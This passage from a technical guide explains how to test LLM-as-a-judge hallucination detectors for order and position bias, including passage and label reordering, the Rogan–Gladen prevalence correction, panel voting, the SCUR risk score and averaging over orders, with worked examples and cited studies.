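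|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro 3.1 | 20% | 11% | 9 points |
| Gemini-Flash 3 | 21% | 15% | 6 points |

Repeating the same prompt produced more than half as many flips as reordering the passages. Paruchuri and colleagues estimate that Gemini-Pro 3.1's flip rate on this many questions is uncertain by about 8 points either way, so the 6-point difference could be due to chance and the 9-point difference is only weakly supported. Subtracting one rate from the other also doesn't show which flips the order caused, because order and chance can both change the verdict on the same question.

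At higher temperatures, the difference for passage order shrank from about 5 points to about 1 in a broader set of runs, because random variation masked the order effect in the flip counts. Accuracy still varied from order to order, so a tester whose judge runs at a high temperature should compare accuracy between orders as well as count flips.

Asking a model how sure it is does not replace the test. When Paruchuri and colleagues tested seven models on medical questions, every model's flip rate exceeded its expressed doubt (100% minus its stated confidence), by 9 to 62 percentage points.

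The tester keeps the answer, the labels and the instructions fixed and changes only the order of the passages. For the Aldery Bridge answer, the tester can try all six orders. Random shuffling shows whether order matters, but not which position the judge neglects. To find that position, the tester can put the passage that settles a claim first, then in the middle, then last, keeping the others in the same sequence. An unsupported claim has no such passage, so the tester can instead move the passage most likely to mislead the judge, such as the newspaper report on the bridge repair.

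Shuffling the sources can change the correct verdict if the question or answer refers to them by position. Paruchuri and colleagues excluded 52 of 70 items from one image set because the questions or answer options referred to images by position. Citations can cause the same problem. If an answer cites "passage 2" and the tester renumbers the passages after shuffling, a correct citation becomes wrong, and the judge is right to change its verdict. To prevent this, each passage should keep its original number when it moves.

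### Where the evidence or the error lies in a long text

When a judge receives one long report instead of several short passages, its accuracy may depend on how far into the text the relevant sentence lies. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) tested this in *Not All Needles Are Found* with four models, again by having them answer questions. They inserted a paragraph of invented facts into text from Balzac's *La Comédie humaine* and asked about those facts, so the models could not answer from memory. They placed the paragraph at ten depths, from 10% to 100% of the way through, and repeated this at ten text lengths up to each model's limit.

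Gemini-2.5-flash and Deepseek-v3.2-chat found the stated facts almost perfectly wherever they appeared in the text. ChatGPT-5-mini's accuracy fell to about 80% when the facts were halfway through. Claude-4.5-haiku did worst in the middle, where its accuracy on questions that required an inference from the facts dropped to nearly 50% before recovering toward the end. All four are cheaper models of the kind companies use for high-volume work, which would include checking every chatbot answer.

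A second prompt told the models to reply that something was not mentioned if the text neither stated nor implied it, and not to make anything up. At full length, this instruction reduced ChatGPT-5-mini's accuracy on stated facts from 89% to 72%. Most of the failures involved facts in the middle and later parts of long texts, which the model tended to report as missing. A hallucination judge works under a similar instruction. If it fails in the same way, it will raise false alarms rather than miss hallucinations, because it will call supported claims unsupported when their evidence lies deep in the source. But this is an inference from question answering, and a judge has the advantage of being given the exact claim to look for.

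Ebrahimzadeh and Salili also scattered ten separate facts through texts of the maximum length. ChatGPT-5-mini answered all ten questions correctly when most of the facts were near the beginning and end, and none when they were clustered around the middle. The paper puts the probability of such a split occurring by chance at about 1 in 90,000. That calculation treats the ten answers as independent, but the model gave them in a single reply to one prompt. One bad reply could account for all ten failures, so the test needs to be repeated with new texts before anyone relies on the result.

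A tester can check whether the position of evidence affects a judge by placing the sentence that supports a claim at several depths in the same long source and recording how often the judge accepts the claim at each depth. The surrounding text should be on the same subject as the sentence, because a sentence about a bridge stands out more in a novel than in a council report.

None of these studies moved an error around inside an answer, so the effect of the error's position needs its own test. The tester can make three copies of a long faithful answer and add the same false sentence near the beginning of one, in the middle of another and near the end of the third. The sentence has to make sense on its own. If the judge catches it in 90 of 100 answers when it comes early but in 70 when it comes late, the judge is checking the ends of answers less well. Inserting the same true sentence in the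 same places shows whether the judge is also more likely to wrongly flag a sentence in one part of the answer.

### Claims in one list

Some developers split an answer into claims and have the judge check them all in one call. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026), a benchmark of six detection methods, randomises the order of the claims as a precaution against position bias. This stops the order from favouring the same kind of claim every time, but it doesn't show how large the effect is. The effect would also be hard to measure with HalluScan's judge, which gave nearly the same score to every answer, right or wrong.

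The best available hint is still Xu and colleagues' finding that a criterion's place in the list affected its score in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. The average gap between a criterion's best and worst places was 0.21 to 0.53 points on the five-point scale, depending on the judge and dataset. The largest gap was 0.80, for Qwen3.5-9B on the summaries. The effect followed no simple rule across judges. Qwen3.5-9B, for instance, scored a story's power to engage readers 0.52 points above its average when that criterion came first, and 0.25 below when it came fourth.

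Order may matter less for claims than for criteria because most claims have a definite right answer. The tester can easily adapt the test by rotating the list so that each claim appears once in each place, then doing the same with the list reversed. Rotating the original list alone is not enough because it mostly keeps the same neighbours together. In two of the three rotations of the bridge claims, the invented claim about the government's funding comes right after the true claim about the reopening date. If the judge passed the invented claim more often in those two rotations, the cause could be its place in the list or the true claim before it.

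Judging each claim in a separate call provides baseline verdicts. These may differ from the list verdicts for reasons other than order, since a judge given one claim at a time has less context for it.

### Source or claim first, reasoning or verdict first

A prompt can put the source before or after the claim. One reason to expect a difference is that most current language models process text from left to right, so their representation of a passage can depend only on what came before it. If the claim comes first, the model can process the source in light of the claim instead of having to find the relevant part afterwards. This could matter more for a 50-page report than for three short notices. But putting the claim first also places the whole source between the claim and the judge's verdict. None of the studies above isolates this choice in a hallucination judge, so developers have no good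 basis for predicting which order will work better.

The test needs two prompts that differ only in whether the sources or the answer comes first. Neither prompt can include a phrase like "the passages above", because it would be wrong in one of them. The tester should include sources of different lengths and report the results for each length separately.

To test the order of reasoning and verdict, the tester uses two prompts that ask for the same two fields in opposite orders. Counting errors on sound and hallucinated answers separately is especially important here, because putting the verdict first made judges of medical and scientific criteria more willing to accept that an answer met a criterion, and overall accuracy can hide this kind of shift. With a reasoning model, the tester also has to hold the amount of hidden reasoning constant. Paruchuri and colleagues found that Gemini-Pro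 3.1 flipped on 41% of medical questions when it had about 1,000 tokens for reasoning (a token is a word or part of a word), and on 28% when it had about 24,000. If one prompt triggers longer reasoning than the other, the tester may mistake the effect of length for an effect of order.

### A hallucination judge with its prompt rearranged

In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) rearranged the prompt of a judge that detects hallucinations. The benchmark tests agents, which are language models that operate software such as websites and chat tools. An agent hallucinates when its action conflicts with its instructions, its earlier steps or what it can currently observe, for example when it clicks a button that does not exist. The judge, o4-mini, scores an action 0 if it is hallucinated, 1 if incomplete and 2 if faithful. Its prompt has four blocks: the task and output instructions,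 an explanation of the risk, the scoring rubric, and the agent's reasoning and context.

Zhang and colleagues shuffled these blocks in two ways and ran all three prompts on the same 160 cases.

| Prompt compared with the original at temperature 0 | Same score | Same score among cases originally scored 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled, version 1 | 87.5% | 95.0% |
| Shuffled, version 2 | 77.5% | 85.0% |
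| Original at temperature 1, run 1 | 84.9% | 84.5% |
| Original at temperature 1, run 2 | 81.9% | 83.1% |

Zhang and colleagues call the judge largely robust. That seems generous for the second shuffled prompt, which changed 36 of 160 scores although its content was the same. But the new order may not have caused all of these changes. Both shuffled prompts also changed the heading levels, and the comparison doesn't include a repeat run of the original prompt at temperature 0. The runs at temperature 1 are only a rough substitute. One shuffled prompt changed fewer scores than those runs did, and the other changed more.

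The results also don't show how shuffling would change a hallucination rate, because they include the number of cases that stopped counting as hallucinations but not the number newly counted as hallucinations.

A developer can avoid both problems by changing one part of the prompt at a time and recording which way each verdict changes. For a judge that checks a list of claims, seven prompts per answer are enough for a first look: the normal prompt, an exact repeat, and five variants, one with the labels reversed, one with the passages moved, one with the claims reordered, one with the claims before the source, and one with the verdict before the reasoning. Testing 200 answers, half of them hallucinated, would take 1,400 calls. Trying every combination of two versions of each of the five choices would take 32 prompts per answer, or 6,400 calls.

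The shorter plan can miss effects that appear only in combination, so an eighth prompt that makes all five changes at once is worth adding. Even if order has no effect, five separate comparisons at the usual 5% threshold have up to about a 23% chance of producing at least one significant result, so the developer should repeat any suspicious result on new answers before redesigning the prompt.

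## What order effects do to hallucination rates, and what a changed verdict tells you

Developers often summarize a judge's verdicts as a hallucination rate, the share of answers the judge flags as containing a hallucination. Reordering the judge's prompt can change this rate even when the answers stay the same, because order can affect both how many hallucinations the judge misses and how many sound answers it wrongly flags.

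### One set of answers, two rates

In this invented example, a system gives 1,000 answers and 200 of them contain a hallucination, so the true rate is 20%. A judge checks all 1,000 answers twice, once with "unsupported" first in the list of labels and once with it last. Sensitivity is the share of hallucinated answers that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of answers without hallucinations that it passes.

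| | "Unsupported" first | "Unsupported" last |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Specificity | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Hallucinated answers flagged | 170 of 200 | 130 of 200 |
| Sound answers flagged | 80 of 800 | 24 of 800 |
| Reported hallucination rate | 25.0% | 15.4% |

Neither rate is right. A developer who changed the label order between two releases could conclude that hallucinations had fallen by more than a third, even though the answers had not changed.

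The direction of the error also depends on the true hallucination rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that a judge's two kinds of error cancel at one true rate. The judge reports too many hallucinations when the true rate is below that point and too few when it is above. The errors cancel at 40% with "unsupported" first and at about 8% with it last, so at a true rate of 20% the first order overstates the rate and the second understates it. If 5% of answers were hallucinated, both orders would overstate the rate, giving 13.8% with "unsupported" first and 6.1% with it last.

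### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the derivation for language-model judges. Let *h* be the true hallucination rate, *p* the share of answers the judge flags, *Se* its sensitivity and *Sp* its specificity. The flagged answers are the hallucinations it catches plus the sound answers it wrongly flags:

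*p* = *Se* × *h* + (1 − *Sp*)(1 − *h*) = (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)*h* + (1 − *Sp*).

Solving for *h* gives

*h* = (*p* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1).

With "unsupported" listed first, the corrected hallucination rate is (0.25 + 0.90 − 1)/(0.85 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.15/0.75 = 20%. With it listed last, the corrected rate is (0.154 + 0.97 − 1)/(0.65 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.124/0.62 = 20%.

The denominator, called Youden's *J*, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags sound and hallucinated answers equally often. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the correction assumes the judge does better than random guessing. A judge only slightly better than chance has a *J* near zero, and dividing by it turns a small sampling error into a large one.

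The developer must measure sensitivity and specificity with the labels in the same order as when measuring the rate. If the developer measured them with "unsupported" first but later moved that label to the end, the formula would turn 15.4% into 7.2%. If the label was last and later moved to the front, the formula would turn 25% into 35.5%. Both results are further from the truth than the uncorrected rates. A developer who randomizes the order for each answer should do the same for the labelled sample.

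### How many labelled answers it takes

People have to label a sample of answers before anyone can estimate sensitivity and specificity. Lee and colleagues give an approximate variance for the corrected rate, which in the notation used here is

Var(*h*) ≈ [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *h*² × *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *h*)² × *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*₀] / *J*²,

where *n* is the number of answers the judge checks, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the numbers of labelled answers that are hallucinated and sound. With 1,000 judged answers and 100 labelled answers of each kind, the 95% interval around 20% is about 7.5 percentage points either way with "unsupported" first, and 6.4 with it last.

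When "unsupported" is first, much of the uncertainty comes from specificity, because most answers are sound and a small change in the false-alarm rate affects many of them. The labelled sample should therefore contain more sound answers than hallucinated ones. Lee and colleagues recommend about (1/*p* − 1) × √[(1 − *Sp*)/(1 − *Se*)] sound answers for each hallucinated one, with the values roughly estimated from a pilot of about ten answers of each kind. Here, that means about 142 sound and 58 hallucinated answers, which narrows the interval to ±6.8 points.

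Yet a developer who needs only one estimate would do better without the judge. If people labelled 200 random answers and counted the hallucinations, the interval would be about 5.5 percentage points either way. Under the large-sample condition in Lee and colleagues' paper, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity would need about 0.89 on both to beat human labels at a hallucination rate of 20%. None of the seven judges they tested on human preference votes from Chatbot Arena met the condition for that task, although GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. The judge becomes worthwhile when the developer can reuse one labelled sample for many later batches of answers.

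The correction works well when its assumptions hold. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, intervals based on the raw rate almost never contained the true value, while the corrected 95% intervals contained it about 95% of the time. The corrected intervals for the win rates of six models on Chatbot Arena contained the true value in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

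*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction in a study of scientific peer review. GPT-5.4 classified 65,704 pairs of review items as similar or not, and people labelled 164 pairs to estimate its sensitivity (0.871) and specificity (0.968). The method's main weakness, which the paper acknowledges, is that it assumes sensitivity and specificity are constant across all 65,704 pairs.

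For hallucinations, that assumption fails if the labelled sample contains only obvious ones. Suppose the judge catches 95% of those but only 85% of the hallucinations in the real data. The corrected rate with "unsupported" listed first would then be 17.6% instead of 20%. The hallucinations in the labelled sample have to be as hard to spot as those in the real data, though they can make up a different share of the answers.

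### When the order changes which system looks better

An order effect doesn't necessarily change a ranking. If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for both systems, and *J* is above zero, the system that hallucinates more will still get the higher reported rate, apart from sampling error, but the gap between the two rates will shrink. A true difference of 10 points becomes 7.5 points when "unsupported" comes first and 6.2 when it comes last.

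Two systems can be ranked wrongly when their rates come from judge prompts that list the verdicts in different orders. System A hallucinates in 20% of its answers, but its measured rate is 25% when the prompt lists "unsupported" first. System B hallucinates in 30%, but its measured rate is only 21.6% when the prompt lists "unsupported" last. Any system judged with "unsupported" last would look better than A if its true rate were below 35.5%. Rates published by different companies could be misranked in this way if each company wrote its own judge prompt.

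A reversal can also happen under a single prompt if the judge makes different errors on the two systems. Suppose system B's true rate is 16%, four points lower than A's, but B's answers depend more on passages in the middle of the prompt, where this judge often overlooks evidence. The judge might then pass 82% of B's sound answers (its specificity on B), compared with 90% of A's. It would report hallucination rates of 28.7% for B and 25% for A. If moving the passages raised specificity on B to 90%, B's reported rate would fall to 22% and B would rank first again. B loses its lead once specificity on its answers is about 3.6 points lower than on A's.

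*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a reversal of this kind on real data, though order did not cause it. Two judges marked Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to biology exam questions. Both judges were much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's. The table gives Gemma's accuracy lead over Qwen in percentage points.

| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
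|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same sensitivity and specificity for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate values for each model | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Using one set of error rates for both models made the comparison worse than no correction. Separate rates removed most of the bias, but the intervals were around 100 points wide because *J* for Gemma's answers was close to zero. PPI++, which starts from the human labels and uses the judge's verdicts to refine them, put the right model ahead but overstated its lead.

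Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each system and the difference between them. This check would have given a clear warning in biology but not in mathematics, where the differences in *J* were small enough to be due to chance. The shared correction still put Gemma 5.7 to 8.9 points behind in mathematics when the models were practically tied. If two systems have similar hallucination rates, a developer should label answers from both and compare them under more than one order before naming a winner.

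### Whether a changed verdict is more likely to be wrong

If a judge has only two labels and its verdict changes when the prompt is reordered, one of the two verdicts must be wrong. Averaged over both orders, changed verdicts are therefore wrong exactly half the time, whatever the judge or task. A changed verdict is more likely to be wrong than a consistent one as long as the judge's consistent verdicts are wrong less than half the time. Evaluators still have to measure how many of the judge's errors show up as changes.

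In the rate example with 1,000 answers, assume that if the judge flags an answer when "unsupported" comes last, it also flags that answer when "unsupported" comes first.

| Answers | Number | Error with "unsupported" first | Error with "unsupported" last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated, flagged both times | 130 | no | no |
| Hallucinated, flagged only with the label first | 40 | no | yes |
| Hallucinated, missed both times | 30 | yes | yes |
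| Sound, passed both times | 720 | no | no |
| Sound, flagged only with the label first | 56 | yes | no |
| Sound, flagged both times | 24 | yes | yes |

The verdict changes on 96 answers. If people checked all 96, they would correct 56 of the 110 errors the judge makes with the label first, or 40 of the 94 it makes with the label last. Either way, 54 errors would remain among the 904 consistent verdicts, about 6% of them. A consistent verdict is much more likely to be correct than a changed one here, but reviewing every change would still miss 49% of the judge's errors with the label first and 57% with the label last.

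The usual explanation for why changed verdicts point to errors is that a position bias can overturn only a preference weaker than itself. With the bias of 0.49 log-odds from the earlier example, the verdict changes only when the judge's probability without the order effect would be between 38% and 62%. A judge with well-calibrated probabilities is wrong in 38% to 50% of such cases. This would also explain why Shi and colleagues found more position bias on close pairs.

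This explanation holds only when the order effect is small. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a study of whether judges favor answers from related models, about 88% of Gemma's choices followed the first position under the paper's model of position bias. A judge that picked the first answer 88% of the time regardless of content would change its verdict on about 79% of pairs when the answers were swapped. Those changes would be evidence of strong position bias, but they would be little help in identifying the difficult pairs.

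The direct evidence on individual cases comes from tasks other than hallucination detection. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a Qwen model that reads images chose the best of several pictures for each prompt. When asked only for its choice, not a full ranking, it chose the same picture in every order on 46% of prompts. Its gain over random selection was 0.123 on those prompts and 0.047 over all prompts. If both figures are averages on the same scale, its choices on the remaining prompts, which changed with the order, were about as good as random ones.

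*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared eight judges on LLMBar, an instruction-following benchmark. More accurate judges changed their verdicts less often when the answers were swapped, with a correlation of −0.957. Part of this correlation is built in, because half of all changed verdicts are errors. The correlation is also between judges, so it doesn't show which of a judge's individual verdicts are wrong.

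A changed verdict fails as a warning of error for Qwen3-1.7B, the weakest judge in that study. It changed 32% of its verdicts and was right only 46.3% of the time. If its accuracy was similar in both orders, about 55% of its consistent verdicts were wrong, making them less reliable than the changed ones.

### Errors that a whole panel shares

A judge can also be confidently wrong, and reordering won't reveal the error. If a judge learned in training that national governments usually pay for bridge repairs, it might accept the invented claim about Aldery Bridge's funding whatever the order of the passages and labels. A second judge trained on similar text might do the same.

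Developers often use several judges and take a majority vote, which works best when the judges make independent errors. Three independent judges that are each right 80% of the time would have a correct majority 89.6% of the time. If all three made the same errors, that would stay at 80%. In practice, errors can overlap almost that much. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on LLMBar rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. These votes all came from one model, though, and its low accuracy would have limited the benefit of voting anyway.

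*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) addresses errors that several judges can share because of a preference for long answers or certain styles, or because of flaws in training data. When such a cause is strong, a majority vote can amplify the error. The method uses the way judges' scores vary together to separate answer quality from other shared influences. Across 12 benchmarks, it reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with existing ways of combining judges.

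To separate quality from bias in continuous scores, the method normally assumes that quality is the strongest influence the judges share. If a shared bias is stronger, the method will treat that bias as quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest a small set of human ratings as a safeguard. Label-free methods therefore can't fully replace human checks for catching errors that all the judges share.

Different judges may also change their verdicts in the same cases. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) compared text-writing judges with models such as Jev, which return only a choice and its probability. Across several kinds of irrelevant change, including changes of sentiment and position, it found that both types of judge tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts. If a second judge also changes its verdict, this is therefore weaker evidence that the case is difficult than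 two independent warnings would be.

The same paper tested five text-writing judges from 2026 and found almost no position bias. For judges like these, swapping the order would catch few errors because few verdicts would change. But some judges still in use are less consistent. In *PRIMEAPE*, judges gave the same verdict in both orders on only 61.9% of comparisons about truthfulness. They chose whichever answer came first on 13.1% of comparisons and whichever came second on 2.4%. The remaining changes presumably involved ties. *PRIMEAPE*'s judges include older and smaller models such as GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, which may explain part of the difference.

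### Position bias and accuracy

A test can also miss position bias if its questions are too easy. Tamba (2026), in *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, gave multiple-choice questions on five subjects to GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3, with the options in every possible order. Over 24,000 calls at temperature 0, the bias was statistically detectable only when a model's accuracy on a subject was roughly between 60% and 95%.

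The upper limit exists because only a model's errors can favor one place. When each correct answer appears equally often in all four places, a model that is always right picks each place 25% of the time. At 97% accuracy, even if every error went to the first option, that option's share would rise only to 28%. At 60% accuracy, it could rise to 65%. Tamba therefore concludes that a missing signal above the band means the bias can't be measured, not that the model is unbiased.

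*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) found that shuffling the answer options in a law-school admission test changed only 0.5% to 6.2% of frontier models' answers. Small models changed 25% to 30% of their answers, but about as many became right as became wrong, so their accuracy barely changed. These changes look like order sensitivity or chance, not a preference for one position.

*Selecting or Solving?* (2026) tested models that check answers about videos. Bias seemed to appear below a minimum level of ability, rather than in a middle range. Phi-3.5-Vision, the weakest model, picked the first of five options 4.4 to 8.0 percentage points too often on one benchmark. The more capable models did not favor early options in this way, and accuracy did not predict bias among them. These models might have no bias, or a ceiling effect might hide it.

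None of these three studies had models judge other models' answers, and a two-label hallucination check may have a different band. Still, a tester who finds no order effect in a judge that gets 98% of the test cases right should repeat the test on harder cases before concluding that order doesn't matter.

### SCUR

*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) proposes a score, Structured Cross-fitted Uncertainty Risk (SCUR), for deciding which of a panel's verdicts to distrust. It needs no human labels and can use several judges' answers under several prompts. Each item has two options, A and B.

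The method starts from the probability that each judge gives option A, calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to its possible verdicts. If the order was swapped, the method converts the probability so that it still refers to the same option. It then fits the following model to the log-odds:

log-odds that A wins = *a*ⱼ*q*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *δ*_c + *κ*ⱼ_c + random error.

Here *q*ᵢ is the panel's shared preference on item *i*, *a*ⱼ is judge *j*'s strength of response, and *b*ⱼ is that judge's general lean toward option A. *δ*_c is the shift that condition *c*, such as a swapped order, causes in all the judges, and *κ*ⱼ_c is the extra shift for judge *j*. Both shifts are zero for the original prompt.

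Half of the items serve to fit the model, 30% serve as a reference group and 20% are for testing. For each reference or test item, the method predicts a judge's probability from the other judges' responses, so a judge can't confirm its own verdict. It then calculates three warning signals:

- **Preference uncertainty (*U*)** is highest when the average predicted probability is close to 50%.
- **Measurement cross-entropy (*C*)** rises when a judge confidently contradicts the prediction from the other judges. It also rises when the judges are unsure.
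- **Perturbation sensitivity (*S*)** estimates how far the changed conditions would move the judges' probabilities on this item.

Each signal becomes a percentile among the reference items. For *S*, the method calculates one percentile for shifts shared by the panel and one for shifts specific to single judges, and keeps the larger. The combined score is

SCUR = 1 − [(1 − *z*_U)(1 − *z*_C)(1 − *z*_S)]^(1/3),

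where each *z* is a percentile between 0 and 1. For one LLMBar item the percentiles were 0.841, 0.778 and 0.754, which gives 0.794. A single extreme signal can also produce a high score. On one Chatbot Arena item, all 17 judges chose the wrong answer. *U* and *C* were unremarkable at 0.652 and 0.482, but *S* was at the top of its range and raised the score to 0.967.

The shifts *δ* and *κ* are the same for every item, so *S* differs between items only because the judges' margins differ. Two items with the same margins get the same *S*, even if swapping changed the verdict on only one of them. The swapped runs also help to estimate the margins, so they affect *U* and *C* as well.

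### What SCUR's results say about order

Ba and colleagues evaluated SCUR with AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen wrong majority verdict a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They compared SCUR with four simpler measures of the panel's uncertainty.

| Benchmark | Changed conditions | Panel error | SCUR | Best baseline |
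|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | none | 19.4% | 0.732 | 0.728 |
| MMLU | none | 23.0% | 0.794 | 0.787 |
| Chatbot Arena | answers swapped | 34.3% | 0.696 | 0.674 |
| LLMBar | answers swapped, instructions changed | 37.1% | 0.654 | 0.640 |
| LLMEval² | answers swapped, instructions changed | 21.0% | 0.632 | 0.603 |

HaluEval is the hallucination benchmark, with 20,000 items and six judges. SCUR's advantage on it was 0.004, less than the usual variation between trials (0.006). Among the half of verdicts with the lowest risk scores, 7.9% were wrong, compared with 8.1% for the best baseline. More importantly, the HaluEval data contain only the original order, so SCUR used *U* and *C* alone. The result therefore doesn't test whether a verdict that changes with the order is more likely to be wrong about hallucination.

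On Chatbot Arena, where 17 judges saw 17,325 pairs in both orders, the advantage was 0.022. Among the half of verdicts with the lowest risk scores, 19.5% were wrong, compared with 22.2% for the best baseline. The three benchmarks with changed conditions all show larger gains than the two without, as expected if order carries useful information. But the benchmarks also differ in their tasks and judges, and LLMBar and LLMEval² changed the judging instructions as well as the order and had small test sets of 83 and 40 items. Ba and colleagues report no version of SCUR without *S*, so their results don't show how much of the gain comes from the order signal.

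SCUR finds some errors that a vote count would miss. When Ba and colleagues compared only items on which the same judges had voted the same way, its average AUROC was 0.693, against 0.621 for the best baseline. The judges' probabilities therefore contain some evidence of shared errors even when their votes don't. But that evidence can be weak, and SCUR's AUROC was only 0.539 on LLMBar items where the panel's average confidence was at least 80%.

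A developer can use answers that people have already labelled to test whether a hallucination judge is wrong more often when its verdict changes with order. The judge checks each answer twice in the usual order and once in another order. The developer then compares the error rate in the usual order for verdicts that changed only with the order, verdicts that changed on repetition, and verdicts that never changed. If the judge returns probabilities, the developer should compare answers with similar confidence, because a change with order is a useful warning only if it helps predict errors beyond what the judge's confidence already predicts. When about one verdict in ten changes, as in the example above, 200 labelled answers would contain only about 20 changes, so the test needs closer to 1,000 answers.

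## Swapping and averaging over orders

The simplest remedy for an order effect is to run the same judge on more than one order. The table lists the options from least to most compute, where *k* is the number of items to reorder, such as answers, labels or passages.

| Method | Calls per case | Effect on position bias | Cases left without a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 1 | Evens out over many cases, but stays in each verdict | None |
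| Two orders, disagreement counts as a tie | 2 | Removes verdicts that depended on the order | Every case where the verdict changed |
| Two orders, probabilities averaged | 2 | Cancels the shift between two answers or labels | Exact ties and failed calls |
| Cyclic orders | *k* | Puts each item in each place once | Few |
| Sampled orders | As many as the developer chooses | Shrinks with each added order | Few |

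### One order, chosen at random

Choosing the order at random for each pair requires no extra judgements. Each system's answers then come first about half the time, so a bias toward one position no longer favours either system overall. However, the individual verdicts are as biased as before. In the earlier example of a hundred pairs, accuracy would be about 75%, the average of the accuracies for the two orders.

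Randomising the label order in a hallucination check averages the rates reported under the two orders without correcting either. In the example with 1,000 answers, the reported rate would be about 20.2%, which is close to the true 20% only because the two errors happen to cancel. If 5% of the answers were hallucinated, the reported rate with the same judge would be about 10%.

### Two orders, with disagreement counted as a tie

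For MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues counted a win only when the same answer won in both orders, and treated every other result as a tie. On the hundred pairs, this rule leaves almost a third without a winner but raises accuracy to 86% on the rest. It would have left a similar share of comparisons tied for the average judge that Ai and colleagues tested on advertisement placement.

A tie makes less sense when the judge checks a single answer, which either contains a hallucination or doesn't. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, 96 verdicts changed with the label order. Counting those 96 as hallucinated gives a rate of 25.0%, and counting them as sound gives 15.4%, the same two rates the developer started with. People have to check the 96, or the developer has to report them separately.

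Disagreement between the two orders can also trigger a further check. *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation* (2026) describes a pairwise method that runs both orders and, if the verdicts differ, adds a separate pass. This pass works out the answer to the question, then compares both responses with it. The method overrides the original verdict only if this pass picks the same winner as the swapped order.

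### Two orders, with the probabilities averaged

If the judge returns probabilities, the same two calls can produce a verdict on nearly every pair. Suppose position raises the judge's log-odds for the answer shown first by 1.0 and lowers them for the answer shown second by the same amount. The judge's margin is its log-odds for the faithful answer without that shift.

| | Margin 0.4 | Margin −0.3 |
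|---|---|---|
| Probability with the faithful answer first | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Probability with the faithful answer second | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Verdict under the tie rule | tie | tie |
| Verdict from the average | right | wrong |

Averaging removes the shift in both columns. The average of two probabilities is above 0.5 exactly when their log-odds add up to more than zero, and in that sum the +1.0 and −1.0 cancel, leaving only the judge's own margin. In the second column, that margin slightly favors the hallucinated answer, so averaging over both orders still selects it.

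Averaging and the tie rule differ only on pairs whose verdict changes with the order. The hundred-pair example has 30 such pairs, and judging them in a random order gets half of them right. Averaging does better only if the judge's margin favours the faithful answer in more than half of them. If it does in 18 of the 30, accuracy rises from 75% to 78%.

The gain from averaging may well be small in practice. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared one order with the average of two for 18 judges on general answer comparisons, and concluded that averaging makes verdicts more robust but not more accurate. One judge, Qwen3.6, did significantly worse with averaging, which needs a valid output from both calls, because the swapped call failed on 67 pairs that the judge had got right in the original order. Developers should decide in advance how to handle a failed call, such as by retrying it.

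For judges that can declare a tie, *TrustJudge* (2025) adds up the probabilities of a win, a loss and a tie over both orders. A second method in the paper keeps the verdict from the order whose text is more predictable to the judge model. That verdict doesn't depend on which order the developer tries first, but it still contains the position shift of the order it came from.

Developers who already call the judge several times per pair can split those calls between the two orders without making any more. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* compared splitting 64 calls between both orders with using one order for all 64, when testing whether a judge had become more sensitive to the prompt's wording. For Gemma, the split design detected the change 95.9% of the time, against 71.5% with one order. For Qwen, the two designs did about equally well, but only the split design also measured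 the effect of order.

### Three or more places

Swapping does not remove all position bias when there are three or more positions. If a developer reverses the order of the labels "supported", "partly supported" and "unsupported", the middle label stays where it was, so a bias toward the middle remains. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) works this out for multiple-choice questions with four options. Combining an order with its reversal cancels a preference that rises or falls steadily from the first option to the last, but not a preference for the two outer options over the two inner ones.

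Cyclic ordering moves every item one place at a time until each has been in every place. With *k* items, this multiplies the number of calls by *k*, while trying every possible order multiplies it by *k*! (*GYROval*, 2026). For five score options, a full cycle takes 5 calls and trying every order takes 120. If each place adds a fixed amount to an option's log-probability, averaging the log-probabilities over a full cycle removes the bias completely. For judges that return only labels, *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) uses a majority vote over the cyclic orders.

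Using a full cycle of orders doesn't remove effects that depend on which items are next to each other. In Ok and colleagues' tests, about one in ten questions whose answers stayed the same through four cyclic orders had a changed answer under another balanced set of four.

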